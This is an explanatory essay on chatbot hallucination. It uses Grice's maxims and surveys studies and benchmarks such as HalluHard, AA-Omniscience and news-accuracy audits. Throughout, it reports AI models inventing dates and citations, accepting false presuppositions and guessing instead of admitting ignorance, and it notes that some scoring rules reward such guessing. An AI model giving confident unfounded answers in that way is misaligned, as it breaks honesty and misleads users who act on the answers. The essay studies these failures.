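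Loose talk does not excuse hallucination either. Someone who says "ten past three" at 3.08 knows the exact time and leaves out detail that nobody needs. A chatbot that says "1928" with no information about the library is making up the date, and people may act on what they conclude from it, for example by planning a centenary for 2028.

### Why invented answers look relevant

An invented answer usually has the form the question calls for. A question about when something happened gets a date, and a request for an article gets an author, a title and a journal. Pretraining can teach a model these forms without teaching it the facts. For example, two of the three wrong expansions of "PGGB" fitted the initials.

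"1928" looks just as relevant to a reader as "1931" because it takes no more effort to read and supports just as many conclusions about the library's age. Wilson and Sperber note that adult listeners know a speaker may be mistaken, or may only want to appear relevant. But knowing this is not enough for a reader to tell that "1928" is a guess.

Irrelevance is much easier to spot than invention. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) gives an example in which someone asks when *Pulp Fiction* came out and is told that Uma Thurman is a very popular actress. The reply is fluent and true, but anyone can see that it contains no date. Raters can therefore mark down irrelevant answers even on subjects they know nothing about, so post-training is likely to be better at removing irrelevance than invention.

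### When relevance conflicts with evidence

A measure of informativeness that Galetzka and colleagues propose shows how a reward for fitting the question can encourage guessing. It treats a reply as generic if it would fit many other conversations equally well. Let $f(c, C)$ be the probability that a model gives to reply $c$ in conversation $C$, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be a random set of other conversations. The score is

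$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{C' \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{f(c, C)}{f(c, C')}$$

and a generic reply scores about 1. Suppose a model gives "It opened in 1928" a probability of 0.05 after the question about the Ardle Bay library and 0.0001 in every other conversation. The reply scores 500. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 everywhere, it scores 1.

Researchers had good reason to discourage generic replies, because early neural chatbots said "I don't know" far too often, even when asked whether they liked films. Galetzka and colleagues also treat agreement with known facts as a separate requirement. But a developer who rewarded this score alone would push a model towards inventing answers instead of abstaining, since the score doesn't depend on evidence.

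A chatbot that doesn't know the answer can still give a relevant reply. The passer-by in Grice's example has no petrol to offer, but he tells the driver where to look for some. Likewise, a chatbot could say that it has no information about the Ardle Bay library and that the council's archives may have the date. It would need some reason to think that the archives exist, because referring the user to an invented source wouldn't help them.

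### Padding, drift and two less obvious failures

Answers can fail to serve the user's purpose in several ways, some much harder to notice than the reply about Uma Thurman. In these examples, the Ardle Bay library opened in 1931 and has never closed.

| Failure | What the user asks | What the chatbot writes |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | When did the library open? | "1931", followed by four paragraphs on the history of public libraries |
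| Drift | A series of questions about the library's early years | Replies that move on to its architect, then to his other buildings, and never return |
| Answering a different question | When did the library open? | "The council approved the library in 1929" |
| Accepting a false presupposition | Why did the library close in 1950? | "Because visitor numbers had fallen after the war" |

Padding takes effort to read and can mislead. Grice thought that excess detail could raise side issues, and that listeners might wrongly suppose there was some point to it. He was unsure whether he needed a separate maxim against giving too much information, because the maxim of relation might already cover it. Padding also adds claims that may be unfounded. If an answer contains 20 unnecessary claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being unfounded, the chance that at least one is unfounded is $1 -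 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%.

Drift is harder to define because people often change the subject for good reasons. It is a failure only if the user still wanted to know about the library's early years.

The reply about the council is true, but it may leave the user believing that the library opened in 1929. A cooperative speaker who knew only the approval date would have said so, and the user may assume that the chatbot would too. Adding "but I don't know when it opened" would cancel the implicature.

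Fitting the answer to the question does more harm when the question presupposes something false. If someone asks why something closed when it never did, "It never closed" is the relevant reply by Wilson and Sperber's definition, because it removes a false belief. But that reply may look like a refusal to answer, while a reason for the closure looks like a direct answer. The legal research tool failed to make such a correction when it accepted a false claim about Justice Ginsburg's dissent. *LLMs struggle to reject false presuppositions when misinformation stakes are high*, a 2025 study by Sieker and colleagues, reports the same weakness.

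An accepted falsehood can also affect the rest of a conversation. Once the user accepts the closure and the chatbot's replies assume it, it is part of their common ground, and the user may next ask what happened to the books. *Why truth matters*, an article on truth and relevance, similarly discusses bullshit and fake news as ways people come to treat false assumptions as true.

### Tests of the maxims

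*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can tell relevant answers from irrelevant ones. It adapts a test for children in which one of two puppets gives a silly answer. When asked "What games do you know?", one puppet says "I know how to play football" and the other says "I know your name." The researchers expanded the original 25 dialogues to 2,250 with GPT-4's help and checked the results by hand.

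They did not ask the models for a judgement. Instead, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers. For models that predict the next token, the score of an answer $a$ with $n$ tokens to a question $q$ is

$$\text{score}(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1 \dots a_{i-1})$$

A model passes an item if the sensible answer scores higher than the silly one, so guessing would get about half the items right. The study tested BabyLMs, which are models trained on roughly as much language as a child might encounter, and OLMo-1B, a small model trained on 3 trillion tokens.

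| Share of items correct | Relation | Quality | Enough information | No redundant information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLMs, under 10 million tokens | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| BabyLMs, under 100 million tokens | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Eight children, average age 6–7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Models trained on more text were better at recognizing relevance, but even OLMo-1B did worse than the children. The comparison is rough because the eight children heard only five dialogues for each maxim. None of these models is a chatbot, so the scores don't indicate how well current chatbots would do.

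The quality column is also weak evidence about hallucination. In a typical item, the question is where someone lives, and the choice is between London and the moon. A model can pass by preferring the more plausible answer, the same preference that leads it to write "1928". A test of Grice's evidence rule would have to use two plausible answers and depend on whether the model had grounds for either.

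In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) checked chatbot answers against all four groups of maxims. They collected 376,350 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries and had three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answer each. Another language model labelled the roughly 1.1 million answers. Most answers met the maxims of quality, but the models tended to be wordy. Gemma 3 generally followed the maxims better than the Llama and Ministral models.

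But an answer passed on quality in this audit if it sounded genuine and reliable. Pawar and colleagues state that their labels do not measure factual correctness, so a confident, well-written invention could pass. The labels for relevance were also poor. When two people checked 150 of them, one judged only 51% correct and the other 73%. The labels for the amount of information were better but still imperfect, as the same two people accepted 71% and 82% of them. The audit is therefore better evidence of wordiness than of relevance.

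### Checking common ground

When a question could mean two things, as it would if Ardle Bay had two libraries, the relevant reply may be to ask which one is meant. People use such questions to check their common ground. They also ask follow-up questions to get more detail, and say things like "I see" to show they have understood.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often GPT-3.5 did these things compared with people. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and requests for charitable donations. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asked whether she meant a head girl,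 but GPT-3.5 congratulated her on her big responsibility.

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked clarifying questions in 3.1% of their messages and GPT-3.5 never did. In English lessons, though, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers.

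The study concludes that training on human preferences makes the problem worse. Raters may well prefer an answer over a follow-up question. However, the study's comparison of two versions of a Mistral model on emotional-support conversations supports that conclusion only in part. After preference training, the share of the model's messages with follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%, but the share that were acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. The model's timing of both also matched people's somewhat less closely, though the differences were small relative to the uncertainty. With a prompt designed to fix the problem, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, more than the 28% for people.

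In a later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed logs of real conversations between people and OpenAI models on ChatGPT-style services and Bing Chat. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn, and compared the logs with conversations in which a person played the assistant.

| | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that ask for or give clarification | 2% | 2% |
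| User's turns that ask for or give clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's turns that go beyond what the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User's turns that correct a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that chatbots clarify a third as often as humans, but the humans in that comparison were the chatbots' users. People who played assistants clarified no more often than the chatbots. These human assistants may have had less need to clarify, since their users rarely had to correct them. The tasks also differed, which the researchers say makes direct comparison difficult.

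The difference in excess information is much larger, which suggests that the chatbots often dealt with uncertainty by covering several possible requests at once. That can work when a user asks for a story and can ignore the parts they don't want, but it pads the answer to a factual question.

Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation but 30% if the previous turn had dealt with one. This may be because early failures cause later ones, or because some requests are harder than others.

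### Why readers trust fluent answers

Grice thought that saying too much could make a speaker less convincing. If someone asks whether a claim is true and the speaker insists that it is certain and lists all the evidence, the listener may begin to doubt it. On this view, padding should make people more suspicious of a chatbot.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. People who saw the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

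People may reasonably take length as a sign of a person's knowledge, because someone who knows nothing about a library would struggle to write four paragraphs on it, but a language model can do so easily. In the same experiments, people judged the answers more accurately when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. So readers can use expressions of doubt well, as long as the doubt matches what the model is likely to get wrong.

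Asking more clarifying questions could have a similar drawback. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that answering such questions may make users feel better understood, and so less inclined to check the answer that follows. If a chatbot asks which library in Ardle Bay the user means, the user's reply identifies the building but gives the chatbot no evidence for the date it then provides.

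## How often chatbots make unfounded statements in conversation

Hallucination rates in tests of leading models from 2025 and 2026 range from about 1% to more than 90%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the tests' questions and scoring, not from differences between models.

### Three rates from one set of answers

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 factual questions correctly, answers 236 incorrectly, and says "I don't know" to the other 164. Its hallucination rate can take three quite different values, depending on the calculation.

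| Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|
| The 400 questions it failed to answer correctly | 59% |
| The 836 answers it gave | 28% |
| All 1,000 questions | 24% |

The 59% measures how the model behaves when it lacks the relevant information. The 28% is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have received. The 24% is the chance that asking a question produces a false answer.

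Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a widely quoted leaderboard from a firm that tests AI models, uses the first kind of rate:

$$H = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

An Artificial Analysis leaderboard gives a version of Grok 4.2 a hallucination rate of 22%, measured as a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly. If the model had got half of all the questions right, it would have answered only 11% of them wrongly. The 22% is easy to mistake for a share of all questions, and a later news article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), reports that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions.

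Tests also differ in whether they count single claims, whole answers or whole conversations. If 10% of a chatbot's answers contain an unfounded claim, and errors are independent, then 27% of conversations with three answers contain at least one. If one error tends to lead to another, the same 10% rate means that errors are concentrated in fewer conversations.

### HalluHard

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) measures hallucination in conversations about difficult subjects. The test has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. One question is how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. Another is a request for five libraries in the programming language Scala that do a particular job. A second language model then plays the user and writes two follow-up questions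 based on the conversation so far, for three turns in all.

Every question outside programming includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. Graders can then read the sources, which helps because nobody can inspect everything a model learned in training. Bang and colleagues dealt with this problem by assuming that models had trained on Wikipedia, but a model may have learned a fact elsewhere.

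An automatic judge does the grading in four steps:

1. It extracts the claims that come with a citation. The researchers then sample up to five from each answer.
2. It searches the web for the cited source, refining its query up to five times.
3. It fetches the full text, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited, and whether the source supports the claim.

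A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either part of the last step. For example, one answer correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, but said the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the test's answers must not change over time, so the claim failed.

HalluHard's rules are strict. In the legal questions, a wrong year or page number is enough to fail a citation, and a claim also fails if the source supports only part of it. The hallucination rates therefore measure unfounded statements, some of which are true.

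To check the judge, two postgraduate students graded more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge's grades matched their shared verdict on 97.0% of the citations and 87.9% of the contents. The two students' grades matched on 93.5% of the citations and 92.5% of the contents. So the judge was about as good as a person at checking whether a source existed, and somewhat worse at checking what it supported. The sample was small and covered only one of the four subjects.

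Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks the whole answer for software packages, functions or options that do not exist. If it contains even one, the whole answer counts as hallucinated. The last column of the table therefore averages three shares of hallucinated claims with one share of hallucinated answers. The table shows some of the 17 configurations tested.

| Hallucination rate (%) | Research | Medical | Legal | Programming | Average |
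|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 88.6 | 88.1 | 55.7 | 74.6 | 76.8 |

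Web search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%. Most of the improvement came in research and medicine. In programming its rate rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%, though a difference that small on 600 answers could easily be chance. By contrast, search halved GPT-5.2's rate in programming but did not lower its rate in law.

Larger and newer models hallucinated less. The average rate fell from 85.1% for the smallest version of GPT-5 to 71.8% for the standard one, and to 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Letting a model reason before it answered helped the GPT models but not DeepSeek's. More reasoning did not reliably help further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% with low reasoning, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Fan and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning produces longer answers, which carry more risk. But HalluHard reports the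 share of claims that are hallucinated, so longer answers would raise the rate only if the additional claims were riskier than the rest.

None of these figures estimates how often chatbots make unfounded statements in everyday use. Fan and colleagues picked subjects where obscure details matter because models had nearly mastered the older tests. The newest models in the study date from December 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones.

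### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation can fail because the source is wrong or because the source does not support the model's claim. Fan and colleagues published separate rates for these two failures on research questions. The rates overlap, but subtracting claims with wrong sources from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source that does not support them.

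| Share of claims on research questions (%) | Wrong source | Right source, claim unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

Search eliminated most of the wrong sources for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But nearly half of all GPT-5.2's claims still cited a real source that didn't support them, almost exactly the same share as without search. This comparison slightly understates how much search helped, because search also increased the number of claims that cited a real source. Among claims with a correct source, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2, and from 74% to 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

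Fan and colleagues think the gap between the two models comes from the kinds of sources they cite. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from a link, while Claude more often cited encyclopedias and similar pages. If they are right, Claude did better partly because it cited pages it could read.

This kind of failure is also harder for users to catch. They can search for an invented paper and find nothing, but a link to a real paper on the right subject looks reassuring. The students who checked the judge took about ten hours on their roughly 120 claims because they had to understand the papers first. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

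### Errors in later turns

In law, research and medicine, HalluHard's rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since the whole conversation goes back into the model each time it answers. As evidence, they counted how often a wrong reference from the first turn reappeared later in conversations about research.

| Model | Wrong references in first turn | Repeated later | Share repeated |
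|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 4% |

Mistakes clearly carry over, but too rarely to explain much of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only ten of its 256 wrong references. An early error could still lead to later ones if it has become part of the common ground, even when the model doesn't repeat the reference.

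The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In the legal conversations, the researchers told the model playing the user to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles, and such questions are more likely to need facts that rarely appear in a model's training data. In programming, the rate fell over the three turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the task narrowing. A conversation that starts with building a whole program often ends with fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

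In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of conversation from the difficulty of the question. They gave models the same request twice, once on its own and once at the end of a conversation on related subjects. The request made sense without the earlier turns. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged which answer was better. If conversation made no difference, the answers from each setting would win half the time.

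For nine of the ten models, the answer given in conversation won less than half the time. It won 40.2% of comparisons for GPT-5 Chat and 47.6% for GPT-5.2. The earlier replies in these conversations came from an older GPT-4 model, so most of the models were not building on their own mistakes. The test measured general quality and tried to exclude factual knowledge, so it does not establish that conversation causes hallucination, but it makes it more plausible that some of the rise in HalluHard comes from conversation itself. Some of the problem seems to come from training mostly on single questions. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on 10,000 artificial conversations, its score on this comparison rose by almost 13 points.

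### Obscure items and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions to see when models abstain. Half of the art and research questions were about real but obscure items, and half were about items that do not exist. One question was about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another was about which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which the researchers made up. Both kinds of question used the same templates, so that only the kind of item differed.

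Models were more likely to guess about the real items and abstain on the invented ones. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a half-familiar name can suppress the model's default refusal. Fan and colleagues suggest a similar reason and add that a guess about a real item has some chance of being right.

Real users mostly ask about things that exist, so tests that rely on made-up bookshops and athletes probably underestimate how often models make unfounded statements.

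### AA-Omniscience

While HalluHard tests long answers with citations, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests short factual answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and are meant to measure what models can recall and whether they recognise the gaps in their knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with version 1.1, which dropped the questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones.

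Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October, gives results on the new version for Google's two Gemini 4 models and for Claude Opus 5.5. They can be converted into the other two kinds of rate. Let $A$ be the percentage of all questions a model gets right and $H$ its hallucination rate as a fraction. The percentage it gets wrong is $H(100-A)$. The net score $N$ is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so

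$$N = A - H(100 - A), \qquad A = \frac{N + 100H}{1 + H}$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which gives $A = 98/1.5$, or about 65%. The last two columns of the table are calculated the same way and ignore partial answers.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of questions it failed | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
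| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

By the published rate, Claude Opus 5.5 is more than twelve times as bad as Gemini 4 Argon. When it answers a question, it is wrong about five times as often as Argon, but it also answers many more questions correctly. The better of the two therefore depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each error loses one point, Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher than both.

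Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models weights accuracy on these questions twice as heavily as avoiding hallucination. A developer who wants a model to rank higher therefore still has some reason to let it guess, though less than under the usual scoring rules.

OpenAI's models often guess. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50% in October, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, all at maximum reasoning effort. A model can have a higher hallucination rate and still give fewer wrong answers. If its accuracy rose from 60% to 70% while its hallucination rate rose from 50% to 59%, its wrong answers would fall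 from 20% of all questions to about 18%.

The rate also depends heavily on the question set. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, Argon's rate was 15% on the old questions. Four weeks later, it was 4% on the new ones, while GPT-6 Astra's rate had barely changed, from 51% to 50%. A reader who didn't know the questions had changed might conclude from Argon's two figures that Google had improved the model.

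In a press report, Voss gives 4.2% as the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon, citing Artificial Analysis. But the firm's October article and its leaderboard both give 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, so Voss probably reported Argon's figure as Carbon's.

A very low rate is not always a sign of a good model, since a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. On a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published before the October revision, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that would know few of the answers.

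### Everyday questions

Chatbot developers have the best view of what people ask, and most people don't ask for the holding of a minor court case or the dimensions of an obscure painting. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran models with web browsing on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic and used another model to find factual errors. For the older model o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong and 22.0% of answers contained at least one major error. For GPT-5 with reasoning, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. People who checked the grading model's verdicts agreed with it on only about 75% of claims, so the exact rates are less certain than the improvement.

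OpenAI's figures for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, were less stable. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the company's September 2026 announcement of the model. Its hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in a copy from a few hours later. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. These changes raised the older model's rate from about three times the new model's to nearly five times. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance, and it continued to change the hallucination figure.

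That same month, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 51%. The two figures are compatible because a model can guess on half of the hard questions it fails and still make few errors overall. But the difference matters to anyone choosing a chatbot based on a single percentage.

Outside researchers seldom see people's conversations with commercial chatbots, but some have worked from public logs. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built a dataset called AuthenHallu from real conversations between people and language models, and labelled the hallucinations by hand. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of the exchanges, and in 60.0% of those about mathematics and numbers. The conversations date from 2023 and involve models that are now very old. The researchers also selected which exchanges to label, so the 31.4% doesn't measure how often hallucinations occurred across all chatbot use, even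 in 2023. Models have since improved most in mathematics, so a similar dataset made today would probably give quite different results.

### News and public information

Journalists have tested chatbots on current events, where they can judge the answers themselves. In a first study, published by the BBC in February 2025, 51% of the answers had significant problems. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC then organised a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

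They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. This figure covers several kinds of fault, though newspapers often quoted it as an error rate. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of the answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The 20% figure is the closest of these to a hallucination rate, but it includes answers that were once true, such as one that names an office-holder who has since left.

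Each answer in a study like this is only one sample, and the same chatbot may answer differently the next day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the responses to 22 of the questions by hand for accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic matters.

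Repetition reveals faults that a single test would probably miss. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer to some question on 5% of days. A test on one day has a 5% chance of catching it. If the days are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in 70 days is

$$1 - 0.95^{70} \approx 97\%$$

The chatbots gave reliable and accurate answers to many questions, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects, such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. But they sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot could avoid the second error by asking where the user lives or stating which nation its answer covers, as with the two libraries in Ardle Bay.

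Full Fact (2026) also reported in August 2026 that several chatbots gave it misinformation when it asked about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Some did so even after the charity had published corrections, so publishing a correction did not guarantee that a chatbot would find it or use it instead of the rumour.

### Why one model can have such different rates

OpenAI's GPT-5 generation is useful for comparison because several groups tested it within about six months. LongFact, in the first row of the table, tests long answers about subjects the web covers well.

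| Test | Search | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, GPT-5 family | Off | Wrong claims | About 1% |
| Prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 with reasoning | On | Wrong claims | 4.5% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-5 with reasoning | On | Questions not answered correctly | 4.9% |
| HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning | Off | Cited claims without support | 64.8% |

Search cannot explain the gap between the first and last rows, because it was off in both. The subjects account for part of it. LongFact's questions cover well-documented topics, whose facts appear many times in training text, whereas HalluHard's cover details that appear rarely. The theory of Kalai and colleagues would predict such a gap. HalluHard also requires a correct source for every claim it counts, so a true statement with a garbled citation passes in LongFact and fails in HalluHard. Nobody has scored the same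 answers under both sets of rules, so it isn't known how much of the gap comes from the subjects and how much from the scoring.

Search helps a great deal when a single page contains the answer. GPT-5 with reasoning and search got 95.1% of SimpleQA right, compared with 49% for GPT-5 in the test by Kalai and colleagues, where the model answered on its own. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so it is no longer useful for comparing good search systems. HalluHard remained hard even with search because its answers must combine details from long documents.

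The judge matters most when the true rate is low. Suppose a judge gets 5% of its verdicts wrong in each direction. If a share $r$ of claims is really unfounded, the judge will report

$$0.95\,r + 0.05\,(1-r)$$

If a judge mislabels 5% of unfounded statements and 5% of well-founded ones, it will measure a true rate of 60% as 59%, but a true rate of 2% as 6.8%. Measured rates of a few per cent may therefore reflect the judge's errors as much as the model's, unless people have checked the verdicts carefully. The judge in HalluHard disagreed with people on about 12% of its content verdicts. The rates reported there are clearly high even so, but the same judge couldn't reliably distinguish a model with a 2% rate from one with a 4% rate.

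Using human graders doesn't remove the problem, because they apply different standards. A broadcaster may mark down an answer for a missing source, and a fact-checker may mark one down for leaving out Northern Ireland, though neither would necessarily call the answer a hallucination.

### Whether the rates are falling

Early figures are of little use as a starting point. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined conversations then used to train and test chatbots. People had written them with a supporting text to hand, yet more than 60% of the replies contained something the text did not support, often an opinion or personal experience. Models trained on these conversations did the same, to a greater degree. The 60% figure therefore partly reflects how people write, and it includes remarks such as "I love that film too", which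 are a different kind of fault from an invented court case.

Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, and they mostly show improvement. When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, the best models scored just above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easy questions from the test. HalluHard's rates fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which came out four months later. OpenAI's figures for typical ChatGPT prompts also improved substantially from o3 to GPT-5.

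Models' tendency to guess when they don't know the answer has changed less evenly. In November 2025, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28%, for the small Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the next two models had rates of 48%. A version of Grok 4.20 reached 17% in 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon reached 15% in September, before the questions changed. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which know far more than any model from 2025, still guess on half or more of the questions they fail.

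Chatbots now make fewer false statements on most tests, largely because they know more and look more things up. How often they admit ignorance varies far more between developers than from year to year. With Gemini 4 Argon, Google sharply reduced how often its model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance, though accuracy on the old questions fell slightly, from 55% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon then raised accuracy on the new questions by ten points, but it also gave wrong answers instead of admitting ignorance more often, with the rate rising from 4% to 11%.
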